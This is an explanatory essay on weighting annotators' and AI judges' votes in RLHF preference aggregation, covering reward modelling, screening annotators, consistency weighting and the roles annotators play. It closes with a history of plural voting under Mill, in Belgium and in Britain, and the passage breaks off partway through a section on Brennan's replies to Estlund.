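# Should More Competent Annotators and AI Judges Get More Weight in Feedback Aggregation?

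## How many judgments become one training signal

Developers of AI systems use feedback aggregation to combine several judgments of the same output into one. They need it because the system learns from those judgments, and the judges disagree. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at that stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a law on internet gambling.

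Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly by training it on judgments about which of its answers are better. Few of the qualities users want in an answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail, can be defined by a formula, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. So developers show a prompt and two answers to an annotator, a person they pay or recruit to judge AI outputs, who picks the better answer. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. The training method that developed around such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

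An AI judge does the same work for far less money. The developer gives a language model written instructions, the prompt and both answers, and the model returns a verdict. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for one from an AI judge. His rule of thumb on quality is that human verdicts are noisy but not very biased, while AI verdicts have little noise and a lot of bias: an AI judge tends to err in the same direction over and over. ("Judge" on its own will cover people and models alike.)

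As of 2026, preference pairs are one of several sources of training signal. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers can reward the model for correct answers without collecting votes. Votes still supply much of the signal when no program can check the answer, or when nobody has written one that does.

### Five votes on one pair

Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. Answer A has tidy comments and a friendly explanation, but it returns the wrong number whenever the list has an even length. Answer B has no comments or explanation, but it is correct. Three of five annotators prefer A. The other two try a list of four numbers, notice the mistake and prefer B.

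A simple majority counts each vote once and picks A, 3 to 2. If the developer has reason to trust the two dissenters more on code and counts each of their votes twice, B wins 4 to 3. Any weight above 1.5 for each dissenter would make B win.

Splits like this are common. In a dataset with four verdicts on every pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better answer on about 39% of pairs, after setting aside those where nobody had more than a slight preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps from votes to model: annotators rank outputs, the developer aggregates the rankings where several people judged the same output, a reward model learns from the result, and the reward model then guides the training of the language model. Aggregation is more than a clerical step, because existing rules would settle the median case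 differently.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has three to five verdicts on each of its more than 40,000 pairs, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) keep the three verdicts that agree most, average them and round to a whole number. They drop the pair if those three verdicts span more than two points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, gives a cruder rule that discards every pair with less than 70% agreement. Suppose the three annotators who prefer A do so only slightly (−1 each), while the two who found the bug think B is much better (+3 each).

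| Rule | Arithmetic | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 votes to 2 | A |
| Double weight for the two dissenters | 3 to 4 | B |
| Average of all five verdicts | +0.6, which rounds to +1 | B, slightly |
| Average of the three closest verdicts | −1 | A, slightly |
| At least 70% agreement | 60% agree | none; the pair is lost |

Keeping the three closest verdicts is a sensible defence against careless annotators, but here it discards the verdicts of the only two people who tested the code. Averaging the remaining verdicts can also produce a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which used the same averaging for an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports an overall preference of zero for 22% of the samples. Wang and colleagues release such ties with their data but do not train reward models on them.

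### From the label to the trained model

Suppose the majority stands and the developer records A as the winner. The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give any answer a score. The usual way to do it rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

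The right-hand side is the logistic function of a − b, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, points out that pairwise votes can therefore determine only how far one answer stands above another, not how good either is in absolute terms.

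In practice the reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The loss is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and it grows as the model gets the order more badly wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, usually in a single pass through the data, because more passes tend to make the model memorise its examples.

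Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, which gives A a 69% chance of winning. If A is the recorded winner, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If B is the recorded winner, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly (the slope of the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31). A label that contradicts what the model has learned so far changes the model more than a label that confirms it, whether or not the label is right.

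Recording only the winner also hides how close the vote was. If A is recorded as the winner, training on this pair alone would push the two scores apart without limit, just as it would after a 5 to 0 vote. Only the other pairs and the short training limit the gap. If the developer trains on all five votes instead, the best-fitting probability that A wins is 3/5, or 3/7 if each dissenting vote counts twice. Coyne treats the choice between a yes-or-no label and a percentage as a separate decision, and argues that it depends on what the developer wants the votes to establish.

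After the developer fits the reward model, it takes the annotators' place. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If enough pairs favour friendly comments over correct medians, that preference can spread to prompts no annotator has seen.

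Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It uses the same formula but replaces an answer's score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, divided by the probability that a frozen starting model gives it.

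Neither route accounts for who cast each vote. Liu and colleagues note that the basic formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A developer who wants those differences to count has to include them, either when adding up the votes or by changing the formula.

### Skill, weight and independence

Skill, or competence, is the probability that a judge gives the correct verdict on a given kind of question. Someone may be right 90% of the time about Python and barely better than chance about Korean prose. This is why Wang and colleagues used separate pools of annotators, requiring relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for each language. The definition also assumes that a correct verdict exists, as it does for the median of a list. There may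 be no correct verdict when a judge has to pick the better of two love poems.

A weight is the number by which the developer multiplies a judge's vote before adding up. Majority voting is the special case in which every weight is 1. Skill is a fact about the judge, which the developer can usually only estimate, whereas a weight is something the developer chooses. The two can come apart completely, as they do when a project pays for experts and then counts heads. (For judges of known skill p whose mistakes are independent, the best weight is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right.)

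Two judges are independent if, given the true answer, knowing that one got a question wrong doesn't help the developer predict whether the other did. If two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If they learned from the same flawed guidelines and make the same mistakes, both could be wrong on as many as 20%, in which case the second vote adds nothing. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same questions more often than they would if the judges were independent. Agreement alone doesn't prove that errors are correlated, because two excellent judges will almost always agree.

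AI judges are the biggest concern here, because many of them were trained on similar data or belong to the same model family. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested a panel of eight AI judges on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers and concluded that adding judges does not necessarily add independent measurements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges amount to two effective votes. If the two dissenters in the median case were copies of one AI model, doubling both their weights would count a single opinion four times.

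### Screening as a weight of zero

Many developers already weight annotators without calling it that. They commonly use some estimate of skill to decide which annotators to remove from the pool, and removing an annotator is the same as giving their votes a weight of zero.

OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers labelled and ranked a set of outputs themselves, compared candidates' answers with their own, and selected annotators using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The final choice was partly subjective, but in effect a candidate with 60% agreement was likely to get a weight of 0 and one with 90% a weight of 1. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), whose dataset is meant to cover a wide range of preferences, reports removing more than 350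 annotators who had failed several quality or performance checks. *VoirDire* (2026) also filters AI judges, keeping those that return valid scores on more than 70% of items and removing any that give every item the same score.

Screening annotators with such checks is a form of skill weighting with only two possible weights. Some checks catch idleness and fraud, which have little to do with competence. But an annotator who clicks at random is right about half the time on a two-way choice, so the log-odds rule would also give them a weight of zero. A cutoff at 75% also excludes people who are right 70% of the time and so know something, and it treats those at 76% and 99% alike.

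Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the combined judgment a lot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate prompts for harm from 0 to 100, for annotators who rated prompts with similar meanings very differently. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a close paraphrase. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The shift was toward higher harm ratings, as the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest.

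Ghafouri and colleagues infer that treating annotators as interchangeable is itself a weighting that counts unstable judgments as much as stable ones. That seems right, though it doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Consistency is only a proxy for skill, since a person can misread "harmful" the same way every time, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting would produce a better reward model.

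So a developer who combines votes has chosen weights, even if only by default. The developer still has to decide whether, and how steeply, a judge's weight should rise with that judge's estimated skill on the kind of question at hand, when the estimate is uncertain and the judges may share mistakes. This depends on what the votes are for, because skill may not matter if the annotators are there to represent the public. If skill does matter, the developer needs a formula for the weights and a way to measure skill, either against trusted answers or with statistical models that estimate the right answers and the judges' skill together from the votes alone. The developer must then decide where to apply the weights in training or ranking models. The developer also needs a test for shared mistakes and some protection against judges who game their weights or keep them merely because they already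 have them.

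## Deciding what the annotators' votes are for

If a developer disagrees with the verdict most of its annotators gave on a preference pair, whether it may overrule them depends on why it asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the developer's freedom to overrule them differs in each.

In the role he calls extension, annotators stand in for the developer's staff, who don't have time to judge forty thousand pairs. The annotators try to give the verdict the staff would have given, so they are wrong by definition if the staff disagree.

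When votes serve as evidence, annotators know something the developer doesn't, and a developer who ignores their verdicts is reasoning badly. The votes may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a lyric offensive.

In the authority role, a verdict counts because of who gave it. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature". He argues that a lone annotator has no such authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has consented to their authority. Overruling that group can be wrong even if the developer is right about the question.

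Each role implies its own way of recruiting, checking and weighting annotators. Coyne describes the recruiting and checking in some detail but says less about weights, so I inferred most of the last column from the other columns.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | How to weight their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Compare their verdicts with the developer's | By agreement with the developer |
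| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Compare their verdicts with trusted answers, or with each other | By skill |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community | Compare the sample with the community | So that each group counts in proportion to its size |
| Authority | A random or representative panel | Check how the developer chose and ran the panel | Equally, unless there is a moral case for something else |

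The table departs from Coyne only on checks against the developer's own answer key. He treats them as a sign of extension, which is right when the key records what the developer likes. But the key for a factual question can come from another source, such as a test suite or the leaflet in a medicine box, and then the check measures skill.

The developer can also calculate weights the same way for extension and for evidence about facts, using a different answer key for each. Both assume one right verdict per question, so the developer can count how often each annotator reaches it and compute log-odds weights from that rate. An annotator who is right about drug doses 95% of the time may match the developer's taste in prose only 60% of the time, and should get a different weight for each.

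The same split in votes can support different conclusions depending on whether the question is about a community's reaction or about a fact. Suppose five annotators are a fair sample of a community, and three of them say an answer is offensive to it while two disagree. The natural estimate is that 60% of the community would take offence. Now suppose the annotators split 3 to 2 on a factual question, where each is independently right 80% of the time and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 4, and two votes on each side cancel, so the majority's answer has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of being correct. If instead the two dissenters are right 95% of the time and the other three only 60%, the majority's answer has less than a 1% chance. The estimate about offence needs no such correction, because the dissenters make up 40% of the sample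 regardless of their competence.

Skill does matter if the developer asks people to predict what others think. Some annotators may be unusually good at this, and the developer could find them by comparing their predictions with poll results. Coyne allows for such people but treats sampling as the default. That seems right, since the developer needs polls to find the good predictors.

A project can sometimes combine roles. Juries are the usual example of combining evidence with authority. People have reason to accept a verdict both because jurors tend to get it right and because the court picked them at random. Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, because a developer can't present a panel as the voice of the public and also remove the members who disagree with its staff. Weighting the members of a panel with authority by skill raises a related difficulty, the same one that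 plural voting (giving some citizens more votes than others) raised in elections.

### What developers have done

InstructGPT, whose 75% cutoff for agreement with OpenAI's researchers came up earlier, is close to pure extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers also hired a second group of annotators without a screening test. Members of the unscreened group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so screening did not increase agreement among annotators. It may have had another benefit, since the test also selected for people who noticed sensitive content.

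For cost reasons, only one person judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons. There was usually no disagreement for weights to settle, so weighting could only have changed how strongly one person's comparisons influenced the reward model. In the same paper, the researchers suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, members of that group might deserve more weight. That suggestion doesn't fit the extension role at all, so one of the other roles would have to justify it.

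The same year, Anthropic's researchers screened annotators by spot-checking their writing rather than filtering them by agreement, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses, and they banned only a small number for very poor work. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Their annotators agreed with them only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result for extension, but Coyne reads the project as an example of the evidence role, where disagreement with the developer is not a fault in itself.

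The light touch made the votes less reliable on matters of fact. The researchers did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The researchers also gave every comparison equal weight, so annotators who made more comparisons had more influence. When the researchers first reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of the data.

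More recent dataset builders mostly screen for attention. *Reward Lightning* (2026) made 5% of the pairs in its video dataset hidden tests and threw out all the data from anyone who failed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. Such checks make sense whatever role the votes play, because someone who hasn't read the answers can't report a fact or even a preference.

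Others recruit experts but give their votes no extra weight. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset with four verdicts on each of 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A majority vote sets the official labels. If both experts disagree with both crowdworkers, the vote is a tie, so the experts can't decide a label on their own. If one expert notices an error that the other three annotators miss, they outvote the expert.

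*Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students compare outputs and dropped the 15% of samples where the students could not agree on which output was better. This gives every annotator zero weight on those samples. Dropping them is defensible in this case because each comparison came with a written criterion, and the annotators had to decide which output met it better. On questions of taste, the same rule would remove the items on which the community is divided.

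AI judges can even reverse a human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which recorded labels to keep and which to flip, then checked some of these decisions against human judgment. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When one of the team's older reward models did the filtering, those figures were 69% and 57%, so the quality of the judge made a large difference. Flipping a label gives the original annotator a negative weight. That makes sense if the annotator made a mistake, but if the label recorded what that person liked, flipping it replaces a real preference with a predicted one.

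Less is publicly known about the big commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's 2023 report on Gemini made only broad statements about best practice and gave no specifics on training or screening annotators. Outsiders can't tell from the report which role the annotators had.

Where these projects sought out expertise, they used it to choose the pool of annotators, not to set how much each member's vote counted.

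### The case for treating disagreement as information

Majority votes and agreement checks both assume there is a right answer. Many researchers now reject that assumption for subjective questions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticises what it calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy, which is treating annotators as faulty instruments that all measure the same thing.

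Two of the findings they collect are hard to explain as random error. People are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. The other finding comes from Jury Learning, a system that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer choose the mix of people on a simulated jury. Changing the mix altered 14% of the verdicts on toxicity. If disagreement were mostly carelessness, the choice of jurors should matter much less.

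Munir and colleagues add that workers who fear a client will refuse to pay them suppress their own view and guess what the client wants. This is harmless in extension, where guessing what the client wants is the job. In the other roles, the developer loses the information it is paying for, and a strict agreement check makes the problem worse.

They also argue that lived experience is a form of expertise. In one study they cite, people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers did. In another, academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. These examples support unequal weights, though not in favour of the people with credentials. Whether a reader understands a text is a fact, and the readers are the best judges of it. Giving them more weight is still skill weighting,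 but with a better way of identifying who is skilled. So the critique of consensus contains two arguments with different consequences. The developer should represent everyone in proportion when a question has no factual answer, but give insiders more weight when it has one and they see it better.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, separate systematic variation from random variation. Someone's moral values, for example, influence what they find offensive in a stable way that a model can learn, and more strongly than their geographic or cultural background does. A slip of the finger teaches nothing. Demographic traits are an unreliable guide to the systematic part. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, they do not consistently explain who disagrees with whom. A panel that is balanced by age, sex and race may therefore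 still be unbalanced in the respect that matters. (The statistical models that estimate one hidden truth from the votes have the opposite problem, in that they treat persistent dissent as unreliability and mark the dissenters down.)

An alternative is to group annotators by how they vote. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both labelled, cluster annotators with similar voting patterns, and train a model to predict each cluster's label. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, eleven annotators fell into clusters of three, three and five. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, models trained this way classified texts significantly better than models trained on majority labels.

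However, Belay and colleagues score the final predictions against majority-vote labels. Their result is good evidence that dissenting votes help a model predict the majority, but it can't establish that the minority views were worth preserving for their own sake, because predicting those views doesn't improve a model's score.

### Opinions that do not hold still

Annotators also disagree with themselves, which theories of perspective don't explain well. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and they concede that disagreement may mix real differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some of their pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Consistency was 73.9% when they had first called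 one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

A rough calculation shows how much apparent disagreement such wavering can produce. Suppose a person leans toward one answer in every pair and acts on that leaning with probability q each time, independently. The chance that two sittings match is

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q = 0.8. Two different people with exactly the same leanings would also match only 68% of the time. A developer would see them disagree on almost a third of the pairs and might conclude that they hold different values. The sample is small and the model is crude, but agreement rates around 70%, like InstructGPT's, are clearly compatible with both stories.

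Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Four looked like task errors, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers chose these cases because the ratings were unstable, and classified them by their own reading, so the proportions don't show that most feedback is meaningless.

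They propose weighting annotators by consistency. The developer mixes repeated items into each person's work, making up about 5 to 8% of the load and numbering at least 15 to 20, and counts how often the verdicts match. More elaborate versions vary the wording or the order of the answers. The developer combines the results into a reliability score and multiplies each annotator's contribution to the reward model's loss by that score. The researchers estimate that the simplest version adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

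Suppose one annotator repeats her verdict on 18 of 20 repeated pairs and another on 12 of 20. Using the match rates directly as weights gives 0.9 and 0.6. That is too generous to the second annotator, because someone who clicks at random between two answers matches half the time and would get 0.5. Rescaling so that a match rate of 0.5 gets zero weight (twice the match rate, minus 1) gives 0.8 and 0.2. Ghafouri and colleagues leave the choice of function open. Twenty repeats is also a small sample, since a random clicker would match on 12 or more of them about a quarter of the time.

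For factual questions, consistency can't replace skill. An annotator who picks the wrong dose 80% of the time is exactly as consistent as one who picks the right dose 80% of the time, because the formula above gives 0.68 for both q = 0.2 and q = 0.8.

The proposal makes more sense when votes are used as evidence of a community's views, because a random answer reveals little about what anyone thinks. Even then, the weights can skew the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so weighting by consistency would make the verdicts stricter. This would remove a bias if careless people drift toward low numbers, but it would suppress a viewpoint if permissive people find these questions harder to answer steadily. The data don't show which explanation is right. Somewhat reassuringly, demographic and political traits explained almost none of the inconsistency,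 so the weights would probably not sideline one recognisable group.

The same analysis gives a reason not to score annotators at all. Inconsistency varied more between topics than between annotators (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008). If nearly everyone answers a certain kind of question inconsistently, the developer should probably rewrite or drop those questions before lowering any annotator's score.

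Weighting votes by consistency seems wrong when annotators have authority, much as it would be wrong to discount the ballots of voters who changed their minds. The developer can instead handle weak opinions by adding an "unsure" option, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend, or by giving people more time and information before they vote.

### One medical answer, three weighting rules

Judging a single pair of answers can involve several roles at once. Suppose a user with back pain asks how much of a common painkiller they can take with a cold remedy. Answer A states the correct daily limit, rather curtly, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist before combining the two. Answer B is warm and gives a full dosing schedule, but its daily limit is too high.

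If the developer asks only which answer is better, each annotator has to decide how to weigh accuracy against warmth and caution. That decision depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A developer that changes priorities in this way can't reuse the old overall verdicts, because they don't record how annotators weighed each quality. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each.

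Votes on **accuracy** are evidence about a fact. If a reliable reference gives the limit, the developer should look it up instead of holding a vote. For a less clear case, suppose a panel of two pharmacists and eight laypeople votes on which answer is correct. Both pharmacists and two laypeople choose A, and the other six laypeople choose B, so B wins a simple majority vote 6 to 4. If pharmacists are right on such questions 95% of the time and laypeople 55%, their log-odds weights are about 2.94 and 0.20, and A wins the weighted vote by 6.3 to 1.2. One pharmacist counts as much as nearly fifteen laypeople, provided that their mistakes are independent.

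**Tone** is closer to extension. There is no correct amount of warmth, and Coyne argues that developers have a legitimate interest in how their own products talk to people. The developer can judge a sample of pairs itself and weight annotators by how often they agree with it. An annotator who agrees 90% of the time gets a log-odds weight of 2.2, and one who agrees 60% of the time gets 0.4. The pharmacists get no extra weight for their profession. If the developer wants a tone that patients like, it needs to measure agreement with a sample of patients instead of with its own taste.

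**Acceptable risk** involves a factual question and a question of values. Experts can estimate how many users would come to harm if the assistant gave out schedules, and how many would be spared an unnecessary trip. But pharmacists don't know better than other people how many spared trips are worth one injury. A representative panel could hear the estimates and then vote on that question, with one vote per member.

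Suppose 52 of 100 panel members vote to allow schedules. Ten members are over 65, an age group that makes up 20% of the population, and 2 of those 10 voted to allow schedules. Counting each older member twice and each younger member 0.89 times matches each group's share of the population, and support falls to 48%. These unequal weights are meant to give every member of the population an equal say, and they don't depend on anyone's competence.

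The developer also has to decide whether the panel's vote is binding. Coyne notes that extension keeps responsibility for harm clearly with the developer, which is a reason to be careful about handing decisions to the panel. A developer who intends to override the panel whenever its lawyers object is collecting evidence about public opinion, and should say so, because otherwise it claims public backing for decisions it still makes alone.

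The developer still has to combine the three verdicts. Coyne leaves open how to do this, though he points out that any single reward score already contains some weighting of its ingredients. In the painkiller case, averaging would be a bad choice, because enough warmth could make up for a dangerous dose. It would be safer to treat accuracy and acceptable risk as thresholds and let tone decide only between answers that pass both. The verdicts also have to be independent. A friendly tone can make a wrong number look trustworthy, so the people who judge accuracy should see only the medical claims.

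## What happened when educated citizens got extra votes

Few people would object to giving a pharmacist's vote on a drug dose more weight than a layperson's. In the nineteenth century, some philosophers and politicians used similar reasoning to propose extra votes for better-qualified citizens. Belgium and Britain both gave some voters more votes than others until well into the twentieth century. Their history shows which signs of competence governments accepted, who ended up with the extra votes, and how hard the rule was to remove.

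### Mill's proposal

John Stuart Mill, an English philosopher, made the best-known argument for such votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class. According to *What justifies electoral voice?* (Turner, 2024), he would still have excluded people who could not read or do arithmetic, who paid no tax or who could not support themselves. Under this wider suffrage, most voters would be manual labourers. Mill feared that they would make ill-informed decisions and practise "class legislation", in which the largest class passes laws for its own benefit.

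Mill argued that when two people with a joint interest in some business disagree and one has to give way, it is less unjust for the person with worse judgment to yield. He applied this only to shared affairs. In a purely private matter, people may follow their own opinion, however much wiser someone else is. In an election, nobody has to give way completely, because the state can count every opinion and give some more weight. Mill thought that having no vote at all was an insult but having fewer votes than a wiser person was not, provided that people could understand the grounds for the difference and see that they were just.

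He admitted that it was impossible to tell which of two individuals was wiser. But he thought one could compare large groups "with a certain approach to accuracy", so he looked for traits that went with intelligence on average.

Mill rejected property as the test for extra votes, except as a temporary measure. Richer people were better educated on average, but wealth depended more on luck than on merit, and a poor person who studied hard could not count on becoming richer. He also expected that tying extra votes to money would discredit the whole idea. A reliable national examination would have been the best test, but none existed, so he proposed using occupation instead. He ranked employers above labourers, foremen above the people they supervised, skilled trades above unskilled ones, and bankers and manufacturers above tradesmen. To stop people from taking up an occupation just for the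 extra votes, he suggested requiring them to practise it for perhaps three years. Members of the professions, university graduates and people who had passed certain public examinations would also qualify.

Mill added two safeguards. The people with extra votes, or the class most of them belonged to, must never be able to outvote the rest of the community, because the educated could then pass laws that favoured their own class. And anyone, however poor, must be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

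He was flexible about the details and wrote that the time had not come to put such plans into practice. But he firmly held that equal voting was "in principle wrong", because it taught citizens that ignorance deserved as much power as knowledge.

### Belgium, 1893 to 1919

Before 1893, only Belgian men who paid enough tax could vote in national elections, and about 138,000 qualified. In April 1893, Catholic and Liberal politicians joined to block a proposal to let many more people vote, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. About 200,000 workers took part over six days, and security forces killed between 13 and 20 of them. Parliament then gave every man aged 25 or over at least one vote, and some men two or three.

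A man got one extra vote if he was the head of a household, aged at least 35, and paid at least five francs in tax. He also got one if he owned a building worth 2,000 francs, or had savings or government debt above a set amount. A man with a diploma from upper secondary school or higher got two extra votes. Nobody could have more than three votes in a parliamentary election, though some household heads got a fourth in municipal elections.

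| Votes per man | Number of men | Share of voters | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853,628 | 62% | 40% |
| 2 | 293,679 | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 223,381 | 16% | 32% |

This system broke two of Mill's conditions. First, it gave extra votes for property as well as education. A diploma brought two extra votes, so every man with exactly two votes got his second for his household or his wealth. These men made up 57% of everyone with extra votes. Some men with three votes had no diploma either, because a household head who owned a house could get three without one.

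Second, the men with extra votes could outvote everyone else. They were 38% of the electorate and held 60% of the votes. They averaged 2.43 votes each, and staying within Mill's limit would have required an average of at most 1.65.

The first election under the new rules took place in October 1894. The Workers' Party entered parliament with 28 seats, fewer than it had expected, and the Liberals began to lose their place as one of the two main parties. It is hard to say how much the extra votes contributed to this, because the electorate had grown tenfold at the same time and a Catholic social movement was competing with the socialists for workers' support. The results also don't show whether men with three votes chose better than men with one, because Belgians had no agreed standard for a correct choice.

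The Workers' Party kept demanding one vote for each man, and general strikes over suffrage followed in 1902 and 1913. The 1913 strike won a promise to limit or abolish the extra votes, but the First World War and the German occupation halted the reform. Changing the rule normally required a constitutional amendment, so politicians who owed their seats to plural voting had to agree to end it. King Albert I promised reform in 1918, and in May 1919 parliament passed an ordinary law giving every man over 21 one vote, without first amending the constitution. The parliament elected under that law amended the constitution afterwards. Belgian women could not vote in parliamentary elections on the same terms as men until 1948.

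### Britain's university and business votes

Britain had an older form of plural voting, though it never adopted a scheme like Mill's. A man who owned qualifying property in several constituencies could vote in each, and university graduates could vote for separate university seats as well as in their home constituencies. Mill disliked the link with property but would have kept these votes until someone devised a more accurate test of education.

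George Shaw-Lefevre, a member of parliament, described the results to the House of Commons in 1892. He had five votes, four from property and one from a university. He knew of an Oxford tutor who had voted 18 times in the election of 1874, and he had heard of a clergyman who collected qualifications as a hobby and had voted in at least forty places at one general election. Mill intended his three-year rule for occupations to prevent this. People will acquire a proxy for good judgment just to get the votes it brings, and it then becomes weaker evidence of their judgment.

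The extra votes also changed who won. The Liberals' headquarters and that of their Unionist opponents agreed that plural voting had given the Unionists 29 seats in the election of December 1910. The Liberal government tried to end the practice, but the First World War interrupted its bill. The Liberals stood to gain from abolition because plural voting was losing them seats. The Chartists, a movement for working-class suffrage, had already spoken out against it by 1842. Parliament abolished plural voting for its own elections in the Representation of the People Act 1948, which took effect at the general election of 1950. Businesses in the City of London still get votes in local elections based on how many employees they have.

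### The demographic objection

Neither country carried out Mill's plan, so their history doesn't show whether extra votes for the educated would improve decisions if a government awarded them honestly. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund gives a reason to doubt that they would, even then. "Epistocracy" is his word for rule by those who know most.

Estlund accepts Mill's claim that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, other things being equal. But he argues this doesn't show that giving educated people more votes would improve government when only some people are well educated. His demographic objection is that the educated may differ from everyone else in other ways, some of which may make their judgment worse. For example, if the people who seek education happen to be more racist than average, and remain so afterwards, their racism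 could cancel out whatever they gained from their studies. The objection doesn't assume that anybody votes selfishly, because people of good will can still have biases that come from their race, class or sex.

Estlund assumes that political power needs a justification that nobody can reasonably reject, and argues that a citizen can reasonably suspect the educated of such biases. That suspicion is enough for his conclusion, and he doesn't try to prove that the biases exist. His argument therefore depends heavily on how little evidence a reasonable suspicion needs.

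### Replies from Brennan and Mulligan

In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, separates two versions of the objection. The first is that it is unfair in itself for some groups to have more power than others. Brennan answers that concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone. The second is that unequal power harms people who are already disadvantaged. He answers that this depends on doubtful empirical assumptions, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem.

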